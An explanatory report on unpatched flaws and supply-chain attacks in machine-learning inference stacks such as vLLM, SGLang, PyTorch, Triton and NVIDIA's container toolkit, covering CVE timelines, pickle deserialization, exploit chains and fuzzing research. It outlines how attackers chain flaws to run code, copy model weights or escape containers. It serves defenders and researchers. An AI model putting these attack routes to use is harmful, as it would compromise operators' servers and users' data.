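# Unpatched flaws and supply-chain attacks in machine-learning runtimes and inference libraries

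## The software beneath a model and the two ways it fails

A trained machine-learning model is a file of numbers called weights. To run it, other software must load the weights onto a processor, pass in an input and return the result. That software comes in layers, from the driver that controls a graphics processor (GPU) up to small packages that parse text or draw progress bars. Many companies, foundations and volunteers maintain it, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines depends on all of them. The software supply chain consists of these suppliers and the build systems and public stores through which their code arrives.

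The chain fails in two ways. Either a legitimate component has a security flaw that the operator has not patched, or a component is malicious when it arrives. Installing updates quickly is the usual defence against flaws, but it also brings in malicious releases sooner.

### One server, layer by layer

Suppose an operator installs vLLM 0.21.0 (May 2026) on a Linux machine with NVIDIA GPUs. vLLM is an open-source inference engine, which is server software that loads a language model and answers many users' requests at once.

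NVIDIA's GPU driver is the lowest layer of this software. It has a kernel-mode component, which runs in the core of the operating system and controls the hardware, and a user-mode library, through which ordinary programs send work to the GPU. Code in the kernel can read and change anything on the machine, so a flaw there can give an attacker control of the whole host. NVIDIA releases security updates for its production branches every quarter.

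Most operators run the engine in a container, a bundle of software that the operating system confines to its own files and processes, though it shares the host's kernel. A container normally has no access to the GPU, so the open-source NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides it. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the toolkit includes a small program, called a hook, that adds the chosen GPU devices to a container after the host has created it but before it starts. The hook therefore runs on the host, outside the container, usually with administrator rights, and it acts on a container whose contents may come from someone the operator doesn't know.

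The container holds the CUDA libraries, NVIDIA's routines for GPU arithmetic and for moving data between GPUs. PyTorch's package index lists several of them as ordinary Python packages. The next layer is PyTorch itself, the framework, which is a library for building, training and running models. It began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation. PyTorch also handles communication between machines, where its developers chose speed over protection. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that PyTorch's distributed features perform no authorization checks, send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. The operator therefore has to supply a private network.

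vLLM runs on top of PyTorch. It began in a laboratory at UC Berkeley, and more than 2,000 people have contributed to it, according to the package page of vLLM (2026). To receive requests over the web it uses FastAPI, which in turn needs a package named Starlette. vLLM's own list of requirements does not mention Starlette. It is a transitive dependency, one that another dependency pulls in. It matters all the same. Debian's *CVE-2026-48746* entry describes how Starlette's trust in the web server beneath it let callers use vLLM without the API key, the secret string that should admit them. (A CVE number is the public identifier of one known flaw.) The hole existed from version 0.3.0, of January 2024, until 0.22.0. The server in this example has it.

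A model also relies on many small packages. vLLM 0.21.0 lists 69 direct dependencies, and each brings in more. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) reports that Arafat measured ten package ecosystems and found that one declared dependency led to a median of 8 to 10 transitive ones. Machine-learning packages can have many more. In one count, transformers, a model library that vLLM requires, had 305 direct and transitive dependencies.

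Everything from the CUDA libraries upward runs under the account that started the server. The operating system therefore gives every layer the same permissions, even though the layers have different makers and different standards of review.

### How a Python install chooses and runs code

The command that installs vLLM names a single package. As it runs, pip, Python's standard installer, works out which other packages are needed and gets them, by default from PyPI, the main public package registry for Python. According to pip's *Dependency Resolution*, pip takes the most recent version of the requested package, reads what that version needs, takes the most recent permitted version of each of those packages, and repeats the process for their dependencies. When two choices conflict, it backtracks by dropping one and trying an older version. pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* explains that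 pip fetches each package's dependency data only on reaching that package, so the full list does not exist when the installation starts.

Of vLLM's 69 direct dependencies, 16 are pinned to an exact version, including PyTorch 2.11.0, and 5 more have an upper limit. The other 48 have no upper limit, and 22 of those have no version condition. Two operators who run the same install command a week apart can therefore end up with different software. A lock file prevents this by listing exact versions and a cryptographic hash of each file, so that every install fetches the same files.

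Pip usually downloads a wheel, a prebuilt package file. It is a zip archive that holds Python source, often compiled machine code, and metadata such as the licence and the list of dependencies. Most of a vLLM wheel is compiled code. The wheels that vLLM (2026) published for version 0.21.0 range from about 240 to 457 MB, depending on the processor and the CUDA version, while the compressed source is 34 MB. Someone who has read all of the source must still trust that the compiled files were built from it.

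A package's code normally starts running when a program imports it, and it then has the same rights as the program. It can open the same files, make the same network connections and read the same environment variables, where operators often keep passwords and keys. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, point out that Python packages share one memory space and one call stack with the program that imports them. Even an indirect dependency can therefore read and rewrite the program's variables and code while the program runs. Python has no built-in way to stop a package that displays a progress bar from accessing the model.

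### An honest mistake or a hostile package

An unpatched flaw is a mistake by a component's developers that an attacker can exploit. Sometimes nobody has written a fix yet, and a flaw that attackers can use in that interval is a zero-day. In other cases a fix exists but the operator has not installed it. Maintainers may also refuse to fix a flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* records that vLLM's team "decided not to fix this issue" in an old version of its engine.

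The mistakes are mostly familiar. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 GitHub advisories that mention language-model software and found no new class of coding weakness. Injection, where a program treats input as a command, was the most common. Unsafe deserialization was also near the top. Deserialization turns stored or transmitted bytes back into program objects, and with Python's pickle format, doing so can run code.

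Sometimes a flaw comes from how two components interact. vLLM's developers meant their service for passing data between servers to listen only on a private address, but PyTorch's default made it listen on all of the machine's addresses. Anyone who could reach the port could then send crafted data and take control of the server, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*.

A malicious package can do harm without any mistake in the code. An attacker publishes it under a misleading name, or adds hostile code to a genuine project, and the operator's own installer brings it onto the system. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe a PyPI package from late 2022 that had the same name as torchtriton, a real PyTorch component. It collected environment variables and files from users' home directories and sent them out. A firewall that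 blocks incoming connections would have stopped the attack on vLLM's data service but not the one that used the torchtriton name.

### The life of a flaw

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a flaw into introduction, discovery, fix and disclosure. For an operator, installation is a further stage. Patch lag is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system.

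Researchers gathered 890 flaws in the Python packages that 52 open-source language-model projects use. Half of the flaws stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the first affected release. Maintainers fixed 68.9% before disclosure and 28% after it, and left 3.1% unfixed. These figures may not apply to inference libraries such as vLLM, because TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 71% of the flaws, and vLLM 0.21.0 directly requires none of those three packages.

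The time between a fix and its public CVE record can vary widely, as two vLLM flaws show. CVE-2025-62372 entered the code in version 0.5.5 in August 2024. GCVE's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) shows that the number was reserved on 10 October 2025. vLLM released the corrected version on 19 November, and the record became public two days later. This roughly follows vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* policy, which calls for a coordinated release of fix and advisory so that attackers have little time to exploit a public flaw that has no fix. For CVE-2026-56340, the fix came out in version 0.13.0 in December 2025, but NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) shows that the CVE did not appear until 20 June 2026. For six months, operators who waited for a CVE before updating had no notice of the flaw, while anyone could look for it by comparing the old code with the new.

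The CVE numbering system is under strain. The US non-profit MITRE runs it with funding from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and 502 bodies may assign numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). They issued about 48,000 in 2025. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November. A CVE number also does not prove that a flaw exists. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 CVEs from a single source, according to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026).

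Most CVEs also carry a severity score from 0 to 10. The scorer assesses how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or a user's help, and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns these assessments into a number, but the assessments are matters of judgement. CVE-2025-30202, for example, concerns a port through which vLLM broadcasts internal data to other machines. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) gives it a score of 7.5, or High, and the only harm it counts is to availability. vLLM's maintainers, in the advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9f8f-2vmf-885j*, call the leaked data "not useful to an attacker", but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* page warns that the same leak can reveal private queries. An operator with confidential prompts cannot tell from the score which view is right.

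Until April 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scored every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database, which provided a second opinion on the submitter's score. It stopped after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and now normally relies on the submitter's score. It prioritizes flaws that attackers have already used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and browsers. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) does not name inference engines in its list of critical software, although NIST did score CVE-2026-56340 within six days.

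The large number of new CVEs may worry operators more than it should. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expects only a small and steady share of them to need fast action, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). This helps operators who can identify the CVEs in that share.

Operators control installation, but it is harder than it sounds. vLLM put out 15 releases between 20 January and 15 May 2026. Security fixes ship together with other changes. The release notes for *v0.29.0* list several fixes along with the removal of ten model architectures, so an operator who serves one of those models cannot take the fixes without losing it. An update can also require changes to the software beneath vLLM. Version 0.20.0 moved to a new PyTorch and made CUDA 13.0 the default. According to NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility*,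 a host whose driver predates CUDA 13 then needs an extra compatibility package or a new driver. Fixing a flaw in the web layer can therefore require maintenance on the host. Customers of a distributor such as Red Hat, which builds vLLM into several of its own products, must also wait for the distributor to release the fix.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this lag in the model projects. Of the 33 that listed their dependencies in a file, 25 allowed at least one package version with a known flaw. When maintainers updated a package for security reasons, half of the updates came within 11 days of the clean release, but only 9 of the 52 projects had merged any security fix. These projects are source repositories, and a company that runs the same model may maintain its servers better or worse.

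### Why prompt updating cuts both ways

The best defense against known flaws is to install each fix as soon as it is available, but attackers who poison packages rely on that habit. pip prefers the newest version, and vLLM sets no upper version limit on 48 of its direct dependencies, so a malicious release of any one of them could enter the next fresh install within minutes of publication, before anyone has looked at it. Freezing every version with a lock file keeps that release out, but it also keeps every flaw in the frozen versions. Operators deciding when to update therefore have to guess which risk is greater at the time.

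### What an attacker gains

Either failure can let an attacker run code inside the server process. That code can copy the model weights, which the process has to read to work, and for a company with a proprietary model the weights are the product. The process also handles users' prompts, which may contain medical questions, source code or legal drafts. It often holds credentials for cloud storage and for Hugging Face, the public site from which many operators download models. In version 0.29.0, vLLM's developers removed API keys and Hugging Face tokens from the startup logs, where anyone with log access could have read them.

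The GPUs themselves are valuable because an intruder can run other work on them at the owner's expense. An outsider may not even need to break in to use the model, because vLLM's API key protects only web addresses that begin with /v1. Other addresses on the same server run the model without a key unless the operator blocks them.

Attackers can also target the model's outputs. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers' aims are shifting from theft and access toward the behaviour of AI systems, such as slowing a system down, flooding it with false positives, or making it less accurate. This damage may be the hardest to notice, because a model that has become slightly worse can look like one that was never very good. Copying a large weights file, by contrast, produces traffic that somebody might see.

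University researchers supply some of the evidence by counting advisories or automatically testing engines, as in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026). Maintainers and public agencies supply advisories and CVE records. Many of the other reports come from security vendors, who often have the best view of attacks but also have products to sell. For example, DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) counts the year's CVEs and promotes the company's new code-analysis product in the same post.

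## Flaws found in inference engines by code audits and automated testing

Researchers look for flaws in inference engines mainly through code audits and fuzzing. In a code audit, they read the source code, sometimes with the help of software. In fuzzing, a program runs the engine on many generated inputs and checks for failures. Researchers can use either method to prove that a flaw exists, but not to measure how often attackers exploit it, because they work on source code or their own servers.

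### The same insecure pattern in six projects

In November 2025 the security company Oligo Security described a flaw in six AI projects and named it ShadowMQ. Large models often run across several processes or machines, and many engines pass data between them with ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library. One process opens a socket, a network endpoint that others can connect to. ZeroMQ's Python library has a function that receives a message from a socket and passes it directly to pickle.

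CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, explains that loading pickle data can run code because the format stores instructions for rebuilding objects along with the data, and Python carries out those instructions during loading. The sockets did not check who was sending, so anyone who could reach one over the network could send a message that ran code on the server.

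In 2024, the company's researchers first noticed the pattern in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. They then found nearly identical code in vLLM, in SGLang (another widely used open-source engine), in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, and in Modular's Max Server. Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had the flaw too.

Developers had copied some of this code between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo Security shows the same pattern in Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM but does not trace it to copied files. The company first found the flaw in Llama Stack, but it may have originated elsewhere. Developers could also have made the same mistake independently, because the function is convenient and its documentation contains little warning of the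 danger.

| Project | CVE | What its developers had done by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default and left the old one unrepaired |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message, in May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack in June 2025 |
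| SGLang | None at that time | Acknowledged the report and made incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None at that time | Nothing |

Meta and Modular removed the cause by using JSON and msgpack, formats for plain data in which loading a message does not run code. NVIDIA's developers instead added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. Outsiders can no longer send a valid message unless they steal the key.

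In the same post, Oligo Security advertises a product it sells to detect this kind of attack. Most of the projects responded with fixes or advisories, so the evidence for the flaws goes beyond the company's own claims. Its evidence on exposure is weaker. The researchers found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, but many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and the researchers attributed only some of the sockets to inference servers.

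### A flaw that vLLM's maintainers left in place

Sources differ on whether the vLLM flaw was fixed. Oligo Security counts it as fixed, but the maintainers say in their advisory, reproduced by OSV under PYSEC-2026-2017, that they decided not to fix it. The same OSV record nevertheless lists 0.10.0 as the fixed version. The vulnerable code was probably no longer in use by that version, so operators who updated were no longer exposed even though nobody had repaired the flaw.

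The flaw is in V0, vLLM's older engine, and affects only deployments that split one model across several machines. The secondary machines connect to a socket on the primary machine and unpickle any data they receive from it. To run code on the secondary machines, an attacker must control the primary or redirect the traffic between the machines. The maintainers expected few operators to use this arrangement but gave no figures.

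Their main reason was that V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, which protects people who run newer versions with default settings. But 21 of the 32 releases that OSV lists as affected are older than 0.8.0 and used V0 by default. Operators of those releases could only update or rely on network restrictions to keep attackers out.

The vLLM maintainers also called the fix "fairly invasive". SGLang's history supports this, since its developers were still replacing pickle in July 2026, eight months after the ShadowMQ post. It made sense for vLLM's team to spend its time on the new engine, which did not have the flaw.

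The advice to use a secure network is the weakest part of the case. A private network keeps outsiders away from the socket, but it does not stop an attacker who enters through the primary machine's public interface. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-22778, that let anyone who could send requests to a server with a video model run code on that server. It affected versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, so eight releases, from 0.8.3 to 0.9.2, had both flaws. On a cluster that ran one of these releases with V0 switched on, an attacker could have taken over the primary with a video request and then used the unrepaired flaw to reach the other machines, even on a private network. Few clusters are likely to have met all of these conditions.

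### SGLang's repeated repairs

SGLang's developers fixed individual instances of the ShadowMQ pattern, but researchers kept finding more. Between March and July 2026, CERT/CC published 14 CVEs in SGLang. Four of them involve the same pattern, a network socket that passes unauthenticated messages to pickle.

Two of the four became public in March. CVE-2026-3059 is in the module for generating images and other media, and CVE-2026-3060 is in a module that spreads input encoding across several machines. Only servers with those features switched on are vulnerable. Orca Security found both flaws and had received no reply from the maintainers when it published its findings. Version 0.5.10 later fixed both, according to CERT/CC.

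In May, the pattern appeared in the scheduler of the same media module, as CVE-2026-7301. CERT/CC contacted the project on 2 April and had received no answer by 18 May. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) states that the scheduler accepts connections on all of the machine's addresses by default, but Antiproof, which found the flaw, lists a host setting that opens the socket to the network as one of the conditions for an attack. The discrepancy affects how many servers were at risk.

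The fourth case, CVE-2026-14890, appeared in July in a backup system for models whose parts run on different GPUs. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) notes that SGLang's maintainers had begun moving to msgpack. But the setting that allows pickle between processes was still on by default, and CERT/CC advised operators to turn it off.

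Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more flaws, again without a patch. One of them, CVE-2026-15969, lets an attacker bypass a loader that SGLang's developers had written to make pickle safe. The loader rejects objects on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can use a dangerous object that is not on the list. The list would have to include every dangerous object in every installed package, which is difficult on a server with hundreds of packages. Another of the six lets a remote attacker copy all the model weights without executing code, by using two of the server's own functions, if the operator has set no API keys.

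These flaws have high severity scores. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists one at 9.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) and another at 9.1 in *CVE-2026-14890* (2026). The scores assume that the vulnerable feature is on and reachable, and they do not measure whether attacks have occurred. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-7301* (2026) lists that flaw with a severity of 9.8 but an EPSS score of only 0.004. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. CISA's assessment on the same page records no exploitation. Attack records would be needed to check the low EPSS estimate.

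### Models that run code when a server loads them

An attacker may not need network access to a server if its operator downloads the attacker's model. PyTorch has traditionally stored models as pickle files, which can run code when loaded. To prevent this, PyTorch's developers added a weights_only setting, which limits pickle to the few types of object that weights need. They recommended it for files from untrusted sources.

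In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a crafted file run code even with weights_only switched on. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and was fixed in version 2.6.0, released that January. Operators who had followed the official advice to use weights_only but had not updated were therefore exposed, and they had no public notice of the flaw for almost three months after the fix was released.

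The setting also protects only programs that use it. CVE-2026-15976, one of SGLang's six July flaws, arises when the server replaces its weights with ones from a Hugging Face repository. In some cases SGLang falls back to loading the files with weights_only switched off, and CERT/CC warns that a malicious file can then run code.

vLLM's developers had a different problem with PyTorch's loader. Users of vLLM can send embeddings, which are lists of numbers, in place of text, and vLLM used the loader to read them. PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off some integrity checks by default, so a malformed input could corrupt the server's memory and perhaps run code (CVE-2025-62164). GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* shows that the follow-up repair was also incomplete. vLLM's developers turned the checks back on while each input loaded, but PyTorch has only one switch for the whole process. When two inputs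 loaded at the same time, the first to finish could turn the checks off before the second had loaded.

Formats such as safetensors, which store only numbers and a description of their layout, avoid pickle. But a model usually comes with other files, and some contain code, such as the chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. SGLang's function for ranking documents ran this template without a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks dangerous operations. A malicious template could run any Python code on the server, according to CERT/CC (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-5760, affects versions before 0.5.11, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*.

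Developers of other engines had already dealt with this problem. The Hacker News (2026) compares the flaw to CVE-2024-34359 in llama_cpp_python, a Python package for the llama.cpp engine, and to CVE-2025-61620 in vLLM. CERT/CC recommended using the sandboxed version of the same template library. The severity scores are 9.8 for SGLang, 9.7 for llama_cpp_python and 6.5 for vLLM, so an operator who sorted flaws by score would have treated the vLLM one as much less urgent.

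A model's configuration file can also point to Python code in the same or another repository. vLLM should run such code only when its trust_remote_code setting is on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes a class of model for which vLLM ran the code even with the setting off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026) describes a second flaw, CVE-2026-22807, in which code from a malicious repository ran while the model was loading.

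In a third case, vLLM's developers wrote the check as a Python "assert" statement, which Python skips in optimized mode. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) lists 0.22.0 as the fixed version, so the example server, which uses vLLM 0.21.0, has this flaw if it runs in that mode.

Operators can try to protect themselves by reviewing one revision of a model and pinning the server to it. According to GitLab, vLLM did not apply the pin to everything it loaded, so some code, image processors and weights could still come from the newest, unreviewed revision.

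### Small faults that combine into a takeover

Some of the most serious attacks combine several faults that would do less harm alone. In August 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, described such an attack on Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose inference server. Triton's component for running Python models exchanges data with the main server through a region of shared memory, and an error message revealed that region's private name. Triton also let users register their own shared memory to speed up requests, but it did not check whether a name referred to a user's region or the server's. An attacker could therefore use the leaked name to register the server's region, read and change its internal data, and from there run code.

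NVIDIA assigned three CVEs (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) to the flaws in Triton Inference Server and fixed them in release 25.07. An attacker could exploit them together without an account. A scanner that rated each flaw separately could easily have ranked the error-message flaw near the bottom.

The vLLM video flaw, CVE-2026-22778, is also a chain that starts with an error message. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers cannot predict where to write. When vLLM failed to read an image, its reply included one of these addresses, which made the rest much easier to guess. The attacker could then send a video that exploited a memory error in the decoder, though this did not work on servers without a video model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the result as critical because it needs neither an account nor any action by a user. Requiring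 an API key did not prevent the attack, because one of the server's routes processed the video before checking the key.

vLLM's own code did not contain the memory error. It was in FFmpeg, a video library that came bundled inside OpenCV, an image-processing package that vLLM uses. A list of installed Python packages would show OpenCV but not the copy of FFmpeg inside it.

### Fixes that miss a parallel route

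vLLM's developers repaired the leaking error message by removing memory addresses at four points in the code. Responses that passed through other routes, including a newer interface compatible with Anthropic's, still contained them. GitLab lists this as one of 37 vLLM advisories in 2026. At least five of the 37 concern a repair that was incomplete or left a similar route unprotected. In one, a limit on the length of compressed audio applied to transcription requests but not to chat requests. In another, a new model's image loader skipped checks that the developers had added elsewhere after three earlier advisories.

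Such omissions are likely in an engine that offers many ways to do the same thing. They also limit what an operator can conclude from a CVE marked "fixed", because the repair may cover only the route the reporter tested.

The number of advisories is a poor measure of how insecure vLLM is. About half of the 37 describe ways to crash the server or exhaust its memory, and two seem to describe the same fault in video handling. Popular projects also attract more people looking for flaws. Counting reports instead of confirmed flaws would be even less reliable, because several reports from March 2026 on huntr's *vllm-project / vllm* page, where researchers submit flaws for a reward, are marked "duplicate" or "not applicable".

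Some flaws survive for a long time because they cause no visible failure. CVE-2026-48746, an authentication bypass in vLLM's OpenAI-compatible API server, lasted more than two years. The security company X41 found it in a source-code audit, and it became public on 2 June 2026 with a severity score of 9.1, according to CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access (CVE-2026-48746)*. A fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have missed it, because the server responded normally without requiring a key.

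### Why crashes are not enough

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 929 bugs in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*. They randomly sampled each engine's closed bug reports up to December 2024 and classified them by hand. Crashes accounted for 65% of the bugs. The other 35% included wrong output (13%), features that did not work, slow performance and hangs.

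The researchers traced the bugs to 28 root causes. Mistakes in managing concurrent work caused 39 cases, and mistakes in managing cached data caused 11. Most of the bugs had nothing to do with security. The sample depends on what users noticed and reported, so it probably underrepresents cases where an engine returned a plausible but wrong answer.

GRIEF, a fuzzer from the University of Maryland and New York University, looks for these quieter faults. An engine processes users' requests in batches. It also stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache and may reuse them when two prompts begin with the same text. A mistake in this sharing can let one user's request affect another's. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, the May 2026 study of the tool, assumes an attacker who has only ordinary access and sends only valid requests.

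GRIEF alters a timed trace, which is a schedule of events such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting, whereas most fuzzers alter one input at a time. It shifts the timing of events, adds or removes them, and joins pieces of different traces. For example, it can time a burst of requests from one trace to coincide with a part of another that fills the cache. It measures delays, memory use and cache activity, and keeps the traces that put the engine under unusual strain.

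### How GRIEF separates faults from noise

Language models make this kind of testing difficult, because the same prompt can give different answers on a healthy server. GRIEF therefore treats an anomaly only as a suspect. It replays the trace with random choice turned off and finds the first position, *p*, at which the new output differs from the old one. It then compares the log-probabilities that the replay gives to the two tokens (words or parts of words) at that position:

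Δ = log-probability of the new token − log-probability of the old token

GRIEF treats a case as a near-tie and does not report it if the old token is among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance. For example, if the replay gives the new token a probability of 41% and the old one 40%, Δ is about 0.025, and a tiny rounding difference could have changed which token was chosen. If the old token had a probability of 0.1%, rounding would be unlikely to explain the change, and GRIEF would report a fault.

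For some faults, the tool can also check the engine's record of cache activity for misplaced data. It reports these anomalies only if they recur in at least two thirds of the repeat runs.

The researchers ran eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and SGLang with a small model of 0.5 billion parameters. They report two CVEs and 15 vulnerabilities, 10 of which developers confirmed. Their table lists only 13 vulnerabilities: seven cases of corrupted or badly isolated data, four of severe slowdown and two of crashes. The table includes all 10 confirmed cases, so the two missing findings must be unconfirmed.

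### Wrong answers, and a dispute about their cause

The researchers tested one cache fault on school mathematics problems with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They ran each problem alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault, with 10 trials each. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model gave the correct total of 87 when the problem ran alone. With the triggering request, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 every time, in fluent prose and with no error message.

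Another example is less convincing because, although the output had changed, the wrong result came partly from the scoring. The model reached the correct answer, 20, and then repeated its working until it hit the length limit. The scoring program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer.

The study links the fault to CVE-2026-7141, but GCVE (2026) has marked that entry as disputed, so it may not be a flaw. The proposed patch did not work, and a third party has suggested a harmless explanation. vLLM groups requests that arrive together, and the shape of the group can change which GPU routine runs and the order in which it adds numbers. This produces small rounding differences, which can change one token and then everything after it. In an experiment described on a personal blog, mohakchugh.is-a.dev, 1,000 runs of one prompt with random choice turned off gave 80 different answers.

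The evidence is mixed on whether rounding caused the corrupted answers. Harmless requests did not change the answers, and GRIEF's probability check should remove near-ties. But when the researchers replaced the text of the triggering prompt with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same. That is hard to reconcile with the study's description of one symptom as a value copied from another request, and rounding could explain it if the groups of requests kept the same shape. Repeating the experiment with the vLLM setting that makes results independent of grouping would be a good test.

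The general danger is real however this dispute is resolved. GitLab's list of 2026 advisories includes one for an arithmetic error in one of vLLM's GPU routines that could give the last user in a batch part or all of the first user's answer.

### One request that stopped everyone else's

In one GRIEF experiment, eight ordinary clients kept sending requests to a vLLM server while another client attacked it by repeatedly sending one kind of request, never more than one at a time. Before the attack, 3,618 ordinary requests had completed, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 ordinary requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds, and then no others got through until the attack stopped. The server stayed up and reported no error, and waiting times returned to normal after the attack.

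*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* reports a 1,361-fold rise in waiting time, but the two medians imply about 1,550-fold. Both figures understate the harm because they leave out requests that never received a token.

The request created extra work for the central process that directs the engine, and the operating system kept suspending that process. Every user had to wait because the GPU sat idle between tasks, not because of a long queue. Fairer scheduling inside the engine would not have solved this, since the scheduler itself was not running.

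The fault is probably the one behind CVE-2026-9540, whose reporter also reported CVE-2026-7141. In *Submit #814645*, Zyz3366 (2026) argues that vLLM's documentation warns about the settings involved but doesn't say that permitted values can block other users. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026), a proposed fix was still pending on 26 May.

The researchers examined a crash in SGLang involving LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that let one model serve several specialized purposes. GRIEF found it in about two minutes. The 53-event trace combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, several adapters at once and a burst of requests for one of them. SGLang could handle each condition separately, but the combination made its scheduler lose track of which adapters it had loaded, and the server shut down. Because the crash came some time after the requests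 that caused it, the log showed normal activity just before the failure. With the full trace, developers could reproduce the crash in about ten seconds.

These experiments used two engines on a single GPU, and the attacker could not choose a victim or dictate a wrong answer. The results matter most for servers shared by strangers. On a server with one trusted user, the same faults would be a reliability problem.

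### Language models that read the code

Researchers now also use language models to search for bugs. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents PHOENIX, a tool for PyTorch, whose code is split between Python and faster languages such as C++. Many bugs arise at the boundary, where the Python code relies on the C++ code for a check that the C++ code doesn't make, or the reverse. Ordinary code checkers miss these mismatches because they usually analyze only one language.

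The PHOENIX tool starts from 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 general descriptions of common weaknesses. The language model GPT-5.4 summarizes each as a pattern and names a piece of PyTorch code where it might recur. The tool retrieves that code, and the model records how properties such as an array's shape pass between programming languages. It then checks whether any property is lost in the transfer. In one case it found missing parentheses in a calculation of how many communication channels fit in a block of GPU memory. PyTorch could therefore accept channel numbers beyond the end of the block.

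The tool raised 36 alarms, and the researchers judged 31 of them to be real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of those, or 72% of all the alarms, and merged 20 of the researchers' patches. Two conventional checkers raised 390 alarms between them, of which one was real. When the researchers left out the step that retrieved the actual code, 60% of the tool's alarms were false because the model invented plausible code.

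Not all 31 bugs are security flaws, and some only waste computing time. PHOENIX does not run the code, so even a confirmed bug may be impossible for an attacker to reach.

The researchers compared PHOENIX's results with those of two fuzzers that use the same language model. The fuzzers found 20 bugs between them, only one of which was among PHOENIX's 31. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method would give a total of about 620 bugs here (31 × 20 ÷ 1). This is probably too high, because the method assumes that both searches are equally likely to catch any given bug, and these tools are good at finding different kinds. Even so, the small overlap suggests that the 50 bugs they found together are well short of the total.

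## Flaws in GPU drivers and container tools

An attacker who takes over an inference engine in a container still has to escape the container to control the whole machine. A GPU makes escape easier, because the container needs access to the driver and a privileged tool has to provide it.

### Why a GPU weakens the container boundary

An operator can keep an ordinary container away from the hardware drivers, but programs in a container that uses an NVIDIA GPU must send requests to NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver. A memory error in that driver can let code in the container corrupt the kernel it shares with the host.

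Setting up a container creates a separate risk. Wiz explains that the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's hook runs before the restrictions on a finished container take effect. The hook also handles files from the container image, the packaged file system from which the host creates the container. The image's builder chooses those files, so if the hook mishandles them, the builder can attack the host as soon as the operator starts the container, even if the engine and the model have no flaws.

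### Three container escapes in ten months

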